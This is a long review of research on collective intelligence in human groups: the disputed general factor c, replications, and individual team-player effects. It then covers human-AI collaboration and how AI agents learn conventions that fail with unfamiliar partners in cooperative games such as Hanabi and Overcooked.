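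In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) tested whether the result would hold for online teams, whose members can't see each other's eyes. They randomly assigned 68 groups of four either to sit around a table or to communicate only by text chat. All the groups worked through a new set of tasks on laptops, including Sudoku, unscrambling words, remembering a video and copying text into a shared document. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance face to face and 41% online. The average score on the eyes test correlated 0.53 with c face to face and 0.55 online.

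Engel and colleagues concluded that the eyes test measures a deeper ability to reason about other people's minds, which is useful even when people communicate in text. But Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) point out in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* that the test also draws on vocabulary, since the answers are words for complex mental states. A large vocabulary would help a team that communicates in writing and has to unscramble words, so the online result fits either explanation.

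### What 43% of the variance means

Woolley and colleagues compared their 43% with individual intelligence tests, where the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance. But this percentage, which is the first principal component's share of the variance in scores, depends on the number of tasks as well as on how strongly they correlate.

Suppose that n tasks all correlate r with one another, and that each score has a variance of 1, so that the total variance is n. The first component is then an equally weighted sum of the scores. If the squared weights add up to 1, each weight is 1/√n, and the variance of the sum is (1/n) × [n + n(n − 1)r], which simplifies to 1 + (n − 1)r. The component's share of the total is therefore

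share = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Five tasks that all correlate 0.27 give (1 + 4 × 0.27)/5, or about 42%. Five unrelated tasks give 20%, because even then one component has to account for at least a fifth of the variance. The same formula gives the following shares for other numbers of tasks:

| Number of tasks | Share if tasks are unrelated | Share if all correlate 0.27 | Correlation needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
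| 3 | 33% | 51% | none |
| 5 | 20% | 42% | 0.13 |
| 8 | 13% | 36% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.22 |

A first component that explains 30% of the variance would be impressive with ten tasks, but with three tasks it would explain at least that much even if they had nothing in common. Chance raises the share further in small samples. Woolley and colleagues used a standard check, parallel analysis, to estimate how large a component random data would produce, and set the limit at 1.38 units of variance, or 28% for five tasks. Their 43% is well above that limit, but the lower end of the 30% to 50% range is barely above it.

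The component also includes variance specific to single tasks. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that excludes this variance, the first factor accounted for 31% of the variance in the first study and 35% in the second. The results from Engel and colleagues are stronger than their similar percentages suggest, because they used eight tasks. Eight equally related tasks would need to correlate at about 0.42 for the component to account for 49% of the variance.

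### A failed replication

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no collective intelligence factor among groups that communicated by computer. According to the review by Rowe and colleagues, the 86 groups thought of ways to bring more tourists to their town, picked the two best of four candidates for college admission and planned a shopping trip. They later ran an imaginary candy company, a more complex task. Results on this task correlated 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15 with those on the other three.

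The review also counts three negative correlations in this study, which must be those among the three main tasks, since the candy company's correlations were all positive. Groups that did well on one main task tended to do slightly worse on the others. Yet the first component accounted for 42% of the variance, almost the same as in the original study, so anyone who looked only at the percentage would have counted this study as a successful replication. With three tasks, a single moderate correlation, positive or negative, is enough to raise the share from 33% to 42%.

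The failure is more likely due to the tasks than to text communication, which can't fully explain it because Engel and colleagues had already found a factor in groups that used text chat. Rowe and colleagues note that there is little evidence that these tasks measure anything reliably, and unreliable scores correlate weakly even when the abilities behind them are closely related. In an experiment from Barlow's doctoral thesis, which the review also covers, groups again did three tasks, and a factor appeared in the 65 experimental groups but not in the 64 control groups. If that result is not a fluke, whether a factor appears may depend on how groups work as well as on which tasks they do.

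### The intelligence of the members

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a different objection in 2017. They found that scores on different group tasks correlated, but concluded that this was due to the intelligence of the individual members. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) quotes their estimate that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, compared with the 0.15 (about 2%) that Woolley and colleagues reported. Bates and Gupta also found no significant role for social perceptiveness, turn-taking or the proportion of women.

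In the original data, measured intelligence does little to explain why the group tasks correlate. The puzzle and typing scores correlated 0.50 with each other, and 0.19 and 0.22 with the members' average intelligence. The correlation between the two tasks falls to 0.48 after controlling for average intelligence, and to 0.45 after controlling for the best member's intelligence. But the intelligence test in the first study had 18 puzzles, half of a standard test, and may have missed much of what the members could do.

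The tasks probably matter too. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tests that closely resemble intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns. Clever people should do better on these when they work together. Typing and planning a shopping trip depend on more than intelligence.

Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review compared the correlations between group members' average intelligence and c in five samples. The correlation averaged 0.10 in the three samples from Woolley and her collaborators and 0.32 in the two from other researchers. The higher figure supports the suspicion that the original studies underestimated the role of intelligence. But it corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance in c, far less than the 80% that Bates and Gupta estimated from 106 groups.

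### Low effort and other artifacts

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found the evidence for c generally weak. They argued that the general factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. The loadings that Rowe and colleagues list for Woolley's first study show what they mean. Squaring each loading gives the share of that task's variance that the factor explains:

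| Task | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.73 | 53% |
| Typing | 0.69 | 48% |
| Shopping trip | 0.57 | 32% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.36 | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 0.32 | 10% |

The factor mostly reflects puzzles and typing, and is a poor measure of how well a group brainstorms. This is a fair objection to the claim that c predicts performance on almost anything, but a weaker one to the comparison with individual intelligence. The average share in this table is 31%, close to the 30% that Rowe and colleagues found when they fitted a single factor to an intelligence test that 85 people took alone.

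Crede and Howardson also argued that two artifacts may have inflated the correlations. One is that some groups appear not to have tried. Such groups score badly on every task, and a few of them are enough to create a general factor. Suppose that scores on different tasks are unrelated among groups that try, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. These groups add 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 to each task's variance, which was 1, and to each covariance, which was 0. The correlation between any two tasks is then 0.36/1.36, or 0.26, which is close to the mean correlation that Woolley and colleagues found.

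The other artifact arises because individuals are nested in groups. If members bring their own abilities to every task, group scores will correlate even if the group itself contributes nothing. Crede and Howardson used simulations to show that most of the shared variance between groups could disappear once an analysis accounted for the members.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the weaker tasks, and that the data did not support the claim that effort and ability had inflated the correlations. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. The two sides also disagree about whether effort and ability are artifacts at all. An employer who wants to predict which existing team will do well on the next job has no reason to remove them, since both affect how well a team does,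 whether or not its members work well together. But a study of whether there is a general ability to work with others has to separate that ability from effort and individual talent.

### Two attempts to pool the evidence

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted results on tasks outside the test. Rowe and colleagues report that the average correlation between tasks was 0.27, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50, and that the factor explained an average of 44% of the variance.

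This 44% appears to be the first component's share of the variance. It can't be the average squared loading, the measure used in the table above. If all the correlations were 0.27, the first component of five tasks would explain 42% of the variance, and uneven correlations would raise that share a little. Each squared loading would be only 0.27, and correlations between 0.12 and 0.50 are too even to raise the average to 0.44. The 44% is therefore best compared with the original 43%, which it matches, and with the 20% that five unrelated tasks would give.

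Riedl and colleagues also found that the way a group worked together predicted c better than its members' individual skill or its composition did. This is their strongest answer to Bates and Gupta. But the measures of teamwork came from the same tasks as the test. Woolley explains in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that the online platform records what each member does during the tasks, and that researchers use these records to judge the group's effort, its strategy and how well it uses its members' skills. This gives the teamwork measures an advantage over an intelligence score from a separate test because, as Campbell and Fiske argued, sharing a method can raise the correlation between two measures.

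Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, reached the opposite conclusion from 745 teams in 13 studies, including those by Woolley, Engel, Barlow and Bates. They sorted the tasks into five types and estimated a pooled correlation for each pair of types. These correlations averaged 0.001. The first factor accounted for 17% of the variance and the second for 15%. The best model had three separate factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks.

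The near-zero average correlation is hard to reconcile with the underlying studies. Woolley's first study had one task of each of the five types, and all ten correlations between them were positive. In the 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, which covers many of the same samples, 163 of 171 correlations were positive. Part of the difference arises because Graf and colleagues left out correlations between tasks of the same type, which tend to be higher. Their statistical adjustment for differences between face-to-face, online and mixed groups may matter more. They assumed that this adjustment moves every correlation by the same amount, so a different reference point would have raised or lowered all of them together. The evidence for several factors is therefore better than the evidence that the tasks are unrelated.

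The collection that Riedl and colleagues analysed has a different weakness. Rowe and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that it contains only the original team's own studies with its online test, about half of them published. The factor appears consistently in these studies, but they don't show whether it would appear with other tests or other researchers.

### Prediction and independence

If c is a real ability, it should predict how groups do on tasks outside the test. Rowe and colleagues found nine correlations between c and performance on such tasks, from eight samples with 857 groups. The average was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Three earlier meta-analyses give an average correlation of 0.28 between group performance and the members' intelligence. In the few c studies that measured both c and intelligence, average intelligence correlated only 0.06 with the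 outside tasks, so c seemed to be the better predictor. But those studies were small, with 366 groups altogether, and their outcomes differed widely.

The nine correlations with c range from −0.15, for how much teams improved at learning from errors in the video game League of Legends, to 0.58, for how fast groups raised their earnings in a minimum-effort game. In the minimum-effort game, each player secretly picks a number and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number picked. It is close to the common-interest games that researchers use with AI agents, because the players do best if they all pick the highest number but risk someone not doing so. The 0.58 correlation suggests that c has something to do with coordination, but it comes from 98 groups in one study, and the correlation for student presentations was 0.11.

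Seven of the eight samples came from Woolley and her collaborators. The eighth consisted of 29 groups that Rowe had tested, in which c correlated 0.10 with the groups' decisions about which equipment to take on an imaginary trek across the moon. With so few groups, this result is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

The search for the factor itself shows the same pattern. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples, 7 of them from independent researchers. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced c in all their attempts, while all the independent attempts failed partly or completely. This is a reason for caution, but the failures differed. Barlow and Dennis found no factor. Bates and Gupta found one and traced it to individual intelligence, which counts as a failure because Woolley's definition requires that c not reduce to the members' intelligence.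 The independent researchers also used different tasks, so their results do not show whether the original ones depended on the researchers or on the tasks.

Most of the studies were too small to settle the question. A study needs about 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and 13 of the 19 samples had fewer.

### One factor or several

A later comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues may explain the conflicting results. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, the comparison found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, which have a clear route to one correct answer. It found several factors for ill-structured tasks, such as planning or settling a conflict, which have more than one good solution and depend more on how people interact. This would explain why Barlow and Dennis found no general factor with tasks such as brainstorming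 and choosing between candidates.

It also makes the factor weaker evidence of a general ability to cooperate. On a logic puzzle, one clever member can often find the answer and convince the others. The general factor thus appears mainly in tasks where individual intelligence is the most obvious alternative explanation, and it is missing from the tasks where teamwork should matter most.

Blanchard and colleagues tested pairs of people on well-structured tasks. They measured abstract reasoning with parallel versions of the same test, one for individuals and one for pairs, and added group tests of acquired knowledge and mathematics. Earlier researchers had mostly used different tests for individuals and groups, which makes it hard to tell whether a weak correlation between individual and group scores reflects the group or the tests. Blanchard and colleagues found that the pairs' collective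 intelligence depended about equally on the members' cognitive ability and their confidence, and less on social sensitivity. Pairs may need less coordination than larger teams, so social skills could still matter more in groups of four or five.

Rowe and colleagues (2024) found that even a set of mental tests may need more than one factor. They gave 29 groups of university students two vocabulary tests, a pattern-completion test, a brainstorming task and questions about a short film. A model with two factors, for acquired knowledge and abstract reasoning, fitted better than a single c. These appear to be the same 29 groups as in the 2021 review, where the first component accounted for 41% of the variance and all the correlations were positive. Scores can thus meet the usual criteria for a general factor and still be better described by two factors.

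Twenty-nine groups are very few for choosing between such models. Rowe and colleagues had calculated that 26 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.52, the figure from the original checkers task, but distinguishing two factors from one generally takes far more data. Individual and collective scores both correlated with marks for university group assignments, at 0.40 to 0.47, so this study gives little reason to prefer either as a predictor.

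The original team has also moved towards a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) examined 22 studies with 1,356 groups, a collection the same size as that of Riedl and colleagues. The best model placed general collective intelligence above three factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

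This model keeps the general factor but is not by itself a new test of it. A general factor above three narrower ones will fit almost any positive correlations between those three, just as a single factor will fit almost any positive correlations between scores on three games. A model with three correlated factors and no general factor would fit equally well. The new analysis is evidence that groups have partly separate abilities that tend to go together, but it does not show why they do.

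### Designing a more decisive test

To find out whether teams have a general ability, a researcher should choose tasks that individuals can't solve alone. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kosinski and colleagues gave people an ordinary intelligence test of visual patterns, then formed imaginary groups by taking the most common answer to each question. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, and imaginary groups of twelve reached 145, although their members had never communicated. A real group would have to beat the imaginary group to show that working together had helped.

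Many tasks in the current test of collective intelligence have a similar limitation. Woolley notes that groups brainstorm best when members work fairly independently, and that a group can answer many problems by collecting members' suggestions and choosing the most popular one. A Sudoku with several possible solutions requires more cooperation, because each number one member enters limits what the others can enter. A test with more tasks of this kind would measure cooperation better, even if its general factor were weaker.

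A study should use enough tasks to show several factors if they exist. Rowe and colleagues cite a minimum of nine tasks, three for each of three narrower factors, to look for a general factor above them. Only 2 of their 19 samples met this standard. Researchers should also fix the tasks before seeing the results, because dropping tasks that correlate poorly with the rest makes a general factor look stronger than it is.

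Each member should take a parallel version of every task alone, as Blanchard's pairs did for abstract reasoning. The researcher can then remove the effect of individual skill from the group's score on each task and check whether what remains still correlates across tasks. A single short intelligence test is not enough, because it may miss skills such as fast typing that raise a group's score without any teamwork. This control is easier with AI agents than with people, because an evaluator can test a fresh copy of each agent alone, so the copy in the group test gets no extra practice.

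An independent team should first repeat the study with the original tasks and then change them. If the team changes the tasks, the participants and the means of communication all at once and the replication fails, it cannot tell which change mattered. Even a successful replication would only show c to be a property of fixed groups, much as a self-play score belongs to a fixed pair of agents. To find out whether individuals carry part of c from one group to another, researchers have to move the same people between groups.

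## Human studies that change the team or the task

A group of three may succeed because one member is an excellent team-mate or because the three happen to suit one another. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by moving people between teams. Contests for AI agents use a related idea when they place an agent in a group of unfamiliar players.

### The same person in several teams

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, developed a way to estimate what one person adds to a team. They first tested people alone on several tasks, then randomly assigned each person to several teams, which did similar tasks together. They used the members' solo scores to predict each team's score and checked whether teams with a particular person repeatedly beat the prediction. They needed the solo tests because a chess grandmaster would improve any chess team without necessarily being a good teammate.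 They assigned teams randomly because people who choose their own teams may join ones that already work well.

Suppose that teams usually score 10 points more than the average of their members' solo scores. Ana, whose solo score is 50, works in three teams:

| Team | Solo scores | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 50, 40, 60 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Ana, Dev, Emi | 50, 70, 66 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
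| Ana, Finn, Gita | 50, 38, 44 | 54 | 58 | +4 |

Ana's teams scored 4 points above their predictions on average, although her solo score is unremarkable. If Ben's other two teams scored 5 points and 1 point below their predictions, his average is zero, so Ana is more likely than Ben to be the reason their team scored 6 points above its prediction. But if luck typically moves a team's score by 6 points, the average of three differences has a standard error of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points, so Ana's +4 could easily be chance.

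Weidmann and Deming's final sample was 255 people from a Harvard participant pool, with a median age of 26. Each person worked in three or four teams of three, making 343 teams. In the memory task, a team had 40 seconds to memorise words, pictures and stories before answering 24 questions together. In the optimisation task, it had 15 guesses, five for each member, to find the highest point of a hidden mathematical function. In the shapes task, it completed visual patterns of the kind used in intelligence tests. Every team had one strong, one middling and one weak solo performer, so that differences in skill between teams would be small.

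For team g and task k, the prediction and the error are

score(g, k) = α(k) × (sum of the members' solo scores on k) + ε(g, k)

where α(k) is how much solo skill contributes to team success on that task. Weidmann and Deming averaged ε over the three tasks to get a team's difference from its prediction, then averaged those differences over a person's teams to get the person's team player index. They also estimated how much people truly differ on this index once luck is removed.

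Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a team's score by an estimated 0.129 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of a similar difference in solo skill. Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams, and the real estimate exceeded more than 97% of the simulated ones (p = 0.026). Without the adjustment for solo skill, the estimate was 0.244, so much of what makes someone valuable to a team is being good at the task.

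### How reliable the individual estimates are

Weidmann and Deming call the estimates for individual people relatively noisy. They do not give a reliability, but their results allow a rough calculation. Solo skill explained 26% of the variance in team scores on the shapes task, 7% on memory and 4% on optimisation. The unexplained shares are therefore 0.74, 0.93 and 0.96. If the errors on the three tasks are unrelated, their average has a variance of (0.74 + 0.93 + 0.96)/9, or about 0.29. A single person accounts for 0.129² of that, or 0.017, which leaves about 0.275. With four teams per person, the reliability is

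0.017 / (0.017 + 0.275/4) ≈ 0.2

and it would be lower if the errors were positively related. A reliability of 0.8 would require about 65 teams per person. The study is thus much better evidence that team players exist than a way of finding out who they are. An evaluator of AI agents would have less trouble, because fresh copies of one agent can join hundreds of teams.

A more serious problem is that the solo tests were also noisy, and any part of a person's skill that they miss ends up in the team player index. To reduce this problem, Weidmann and Deming used all three solo scores to predict each team result. This lowered the effect from 0.129 to 0.106, which was significant only at the 10% level. They also simulated noisier solo tests and obtained an effect of 0.159 after an adjustment based on the tests' internal consistency.

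The simulations in the supplement to *Team Players* seem to support a different conclusion, that noise in the solo tests inflates the effect. The effect rises steadily from 0.107 with no added noise to 0.152 with the most. The noise already in the tests has probably inflated it too, in which case perfect tests would give an effect below 0.107.

### Social perceptiveness, intelligence and effort

The team player index correlated 0.156 with scores on a 26-question version of Reading the Mind in the Eyes (p = 0.012). The index's low reliability (0.2) weakens this correlation. Dividing by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of about 0.35 for a perfectly measured index. A large vocabulary is less likely to explain the link than in some earlier studies, because Weidmann and Deming gave participants links to definitions of the words. The index was not significantly related to age,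 gender, education or any of the three personality traits they measured.

The index's correlation with intelligence was 0.045 when Weidmann and Deming adjusted for solo skill and 0.374 when they didn't. They conclude that being a good team player is distinct from general ability. But their intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, was also the solo test for the shapes task, so the adjustment had already removed most of the link between intelligence and the index on that task. The low correlation therefore shows that intelligence helps a team mainly through members' skill at the task. It is weaker evidence that intelligence has nothing to do with teamwork.

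Good team players may help their teams partly by getting others to try harder. In 92% of teams, members divided the memory task so that each studied only words, only pictures or only stories. Participants whose team-mates scored one standard deviation higher on the eyes test remembered their own material 0.09 standard deviations better, although their team-mates had not seen it. Participants received a fixed payment whatever their score, so their effort could easily have varied. The index may therefore reflect both cooperative ability and an ability to motivate others.

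### From one task to another

A general cooperative ability should help a person's teams on different tasks as well as with different team-mates. When Weidmann and Deming analysed each task separately, the standard deviation of the team player effect was 0.28 for memory, 0.24 for optimisation and 0.19 for shapes. The overall index averages the three tasks, so its standard deviation depends on whether the same people are good team players on all of them. If they are, it should be

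(0.28 + 0.24 + 0.19) / 3 ≈ 0.24

If being a good team player on one task is unrelated to being one on another, it should be

√(0.28² + 0.24² + 0.19²) / 3 ≈ 0.14

The actual figure was 0.13. People seem to have carried something from team to team, but there is little sign that it was the same thing for each task. The evidence is weak because all four estimates are imprecise, and a moderate correlation between tasks could have produced similar figures. The eyes test, which measures social perceptiveness, correlated 0.14 with the memory index and 0.15 with the shapes index, but −0.01 with the optimisation index.

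Weidmann and Deming tested transfer directly with a fourth task, in which 85 teams worked out which digit each of ten letters stood for. They chose it because groups usually do better at it than the sum of their members. Teams with a higher average index solved the code in fewer steps, but the correlation was only 0.145 and not statistically significant (p = 0.185). In an exploratory comparison, having at least one member more than a standard deviation above average correlated more strongly with success (0.223, p = 0.041).

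Neither result is much evidence for or against transfer. The index is so unreliable that even a fully general ability could produce a small correlation. The correlation could also be inflated, because the 85 teams did the code task in the same session as one set of the three main tasks, and those results contributed to their members' indices. A team that got on unusually well that day would have raised both its code-task score and its members' indices, even if none of its members was a good team player elsewhere.

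### People who work with an AI model

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) asked whether skill at working with an AI model differs from skill at working alone. They analysed 667 people's answers to reasoning questions, with and without an AI assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23.

They used item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, it assumes that

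probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. In their model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the data support separating the two abilities. The separation improved predictive accuracy by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone.

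Copying the AI's answers is unlikely to explain the whole gain. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the questions it could solve (correlation 0.80, interval 0.53 to 0.96). Some of the improvement on questions the AI couldn't solve might still come from having a second try, because people had already answered them alone.

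The model assumes that a person's skill at working with the AI is the same number for every question. If one user has a collaborative ability of 1 and another has 0, the first has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and the second has a 50% chance. On a question of difficulty 2, their chances fall to 27% and 12%, but the gap in ability is still 1. The model would be wrong if some people worked well with the AI only on easy questions and others only on hard ones. Riedl and Rosas report that allowing for such differences did not improve the model's predictions, although they had enough data to detect fairly small ones.

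Item response models also normally assume that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, which may fail if people learn how to use the assistant as they go. More importantly, each person had only one AI partner, so the data cannot separate a person's general skill at working with AI from how well that person suits the particular model, as Riedl and Rosas note. Weidmann and Deming's participants had several sets of team-mates, so their study could average over differences in fit. Riedl and Weidmann's result therefore shows that joint performance involves more than solo skill, but it does not show that the extra ability would carry over to another partner.

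A model's solo score also poorly predicts how well it performs with a person. *ChatBench* turned 396 multiple-choice exam questions into conversations between users and two language models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of users working with them.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that includes a control for solo skill. Its tasks include negotiations, coding problems and cases from medical and aviation records. Each model is scored only on tasks it can solve alone when it has all the information. This removes the simplest explanation for a team's failure, that the agent could not do the work. The control is coarser than Weidmann and Deming's, because two models that can both solve a task alone may differ in how easily they do it. If the set of tasks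 differs between models, the stronger ones may also face harder tasks.

### The same question across twenty tasks

Studies that change only the team don't show how far their results depend on the task. *The Task Space* describes 102 tasks from published research on 24 dimensions. A panel of 121 raters scored the tasks on 23 of these dimensions by answering questions such as whether a task has an objectively correct solution and whether members can usefully divide it. The researchers themselves rated the remaining dimension, conflict between members' interests. Each task becomes a list of 24 numbers between 0 and 1, so researchers can calculate how similar any two tasks are and choose a varied sample.

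The researchers then chose 20 tasks and made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each. They assigned 1,231 people to work alone (193 people), in groups of three (134 groups) or in groups of six (106 groups). For comparison, they formed imaginary groups of the same sizes from people who had worked alone. A real group has a weak advantage if it beats a randomly chosen member of the imaginary group, and a strong advantage if it beats its best member.

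Groups had a weak advantage in 19 of the 20 tasks but a strong one in only five. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Groups beat the best individual at making words from letters, but not at writing advertisements, although both tasks involve generating ideas. Making the task harder increased groups' weak advantage in assigning students to rooms, but reduced it in Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions.

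A group's strong advantage over the best individual does not always require much cooperation. When groups thought of ways to sort foods into categories, they produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately and combining their lists might have done better.

These differences were partly predictable. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 15 tasks and used it to predict the strong advantage in the other five. Its typical error was 0.28. A model that used a traditional classification of tasks into types had an error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the task. For weak advantage, the two models' errors were 0.58 and 0.77. Groups tended to do better when an answer could be shown to be correct, and worse when members could not be sure a solution would work. The confidence intervals come from resampling data from the same five test tasks, so they understate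 how much the accuracy might change with five other tasks.

A single score is therefore weak evidence of how well people, or AI agents, work together in general. Someone who studied only word-making would conclude that groups beat their best members, while someone who studied only Whac-a-Mole would conclude the opposite. Similarly, when an AI team beats a single agent at one game, its advantage may come from features of that game, such as answers that are easy to check, and disappear in a game without them.

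But this does not rule out a stable ranking of teams. Suppose that three teams have the following scores relative to the best individual, with two possible outcomes for Whac-a-Mole:

| Team | Word-making | Whac-a-Mole, same order | Whac-a-Mole, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average falls from 1.5 to 0.4 in both cases, so the advantage of working in a group depends heavily on the task. Team A is the best at both tasks if the order stays the same, but if the order reverses, word-making scores would be a misleading guide to performance at Whac-a-Mole. The stability of the ranking depends on the team-by-task variance, not on how much the tasks differ on average.

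The published comparisons average over the teams in each condition, so they can't distinguish these two outcomes. But each group did five tasks, so the same data could show whether groups rank in the same order from task to task. To find out whether individuals do, researchers would have to put the same people into several teams on each of several very different tasks, and also test each person alone on every task.

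## Training agents on some cooperative games and testing them on others

Researchers can start with an untrained AI agent, choose which games and partners it trains with, and then test it on something new. They can't control a human volunteer's past experience in this way. If agents trained in many kitchens do better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in one, and the learning algorithm, amount of training and test are the same, then the extra kitchens must have caused the difference. A correlation between scores on two games can't show causation, because agents that do well in both may simply be larger or newer.

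A transfer experiment can give an agent a new partner in a familiar kitchen, a new kitchen with the same rules, or a game with different rules. Success at one does not imply success at the others, since an agent that can cooperate with any partner in one kitchen may be unable to find the ingredients in another. The main transfer experiments use common-interest games, so they test agents' ability to cooperate rather than their disposition to do so.

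### How two good players fail together

The early self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked did badly with strangers partly because of habits that *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls "arbitrary handshakes". Jha, Carvalho and colleagues give an example from the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). After one training run, the cooks circled the counter clockwise and the upper cook did more of the work. After another, they circled anticlockwise and the lower cook did more. Each pair worked well together, but a cook from one pair struggled with a cook from the other.

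*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which one agent has learned always to pick green and another always to pick purple. Suppose that both players get 1 point if their colours match and nothing otherwise:

| | Partner picks green | Partner picks purple |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks green | 1 | 0 |
| Agent picks purple | 0 | 1 |

If an agent picks green with probability p, its expected score with a copy of itself is p² + (1 − p)². The slope, 4p − 2, is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative below it, so an agent that starts at 0.51 learns to pick green every time, and one that starts at 0.49 learns to pick purple. Which convention a run ends with depends on chance, and after that neither copy can gain by switching colour alone. Jha's team contrast this with games of pure conflict, where an opponent learns to exploit any fixed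 habit, so the agent keeps facing new situations.

Suppose ten training runs produce five green agents and five purple ones. All ten score 1 in self-play. Of the 45 possible pairs, only 20 share a convention, so the average cross-play score is 20/45, or 0.44. If all ten runs had produced green agents, the cross-play score would have been 1, even though none of them could coordinate with a purple partner. For this reason, Jha and colleagues also paired agents that had learned by different algorithms.

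The problem gets worse as the number of possible conventions grows. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and have to cover four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

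### Varying the partners

The obvious remedy is to train an agent with partners that follow different conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reviews several ways to create these partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, researchers train several pairs of agents from different random seeds and save copies from the start, middle and end of training, so the copies differ in habits and skill. They then train a new agent with all of these copies, which no longer learn.

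In a single round of the colour game, this training would not help, because either colour scores 0.5 on average against an even mix of partners. Over ten rounds, the agent can learn to guess once and then copy its partner's last choice. With a partner that never changes colour, it would average 9.5 points (0.5 from the guess and 9 from the remaining rounds), compared with 5 for an agent that always picks the same colour. But two copiers would average only 5 together, because if they start with different colours, they swap every round and never match. An agent that keeps its colour after a match and guesses again after a mismatch would average about 9, both with a copy of itself and with a partner that never changes. Practice with unchanging partners may therefore be poor preparation for partners that adapt. The difference also matters for testing, because human partners adapt to an agent,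 as *CooT* (2025) points out, whereas many simulated partners do not.

In tests by Kang and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play raised agents' average score with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring from 41 to 166. It also lowered their score with copies of themselves from 287 to 159, so some of the lost skill was useful only with a familiar partner.

Other researchers have tried to make the partners more varied. Maximum Entropy Population training rewards a population for behaving in varied ways. Efficient End-to-End Training mixes random moves into the partner's play and teaches the agent to predict the partner's next move. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the resources needed to train large populations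 by letting agents share part of their networks.

In most of these studies, a "stranger" is an agent produced by the same code from a different random seed. Agents built independently by two companies would differ in many other ways. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated such differences in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by changing details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, which produced 22 versions of one training program. They dropped 11 versions whose agents played badly even with copies of themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Different seeds were therefore an adequate substitute here, but the test covered only one game and one method, Other-Play, which is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, and independent developers might not choose the same method.

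### Varying the kitchens

Jha and colleagues took the opposite approach in Cross-Environment Cooperation, where an agent trains only with copies of itself but the environment changes from one episode to the next. If S(a, p, m) is the score of agent a with partner p in layout m, population training maximises the average of S(a, p, m) over many partners in one layout, whereas Cross-Environment Cooperation maximises the average of S(a, a, m) over many layouts.

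Training on varied layouts helps agents work with new partners, probably because a habit such as "move to the third cell from the left" stops working when the objects move. The agent has to learn rules about the objects themselves, such as taking onions to a pot, and agents trained in different runs are more likely to learn the same rules than the same route.

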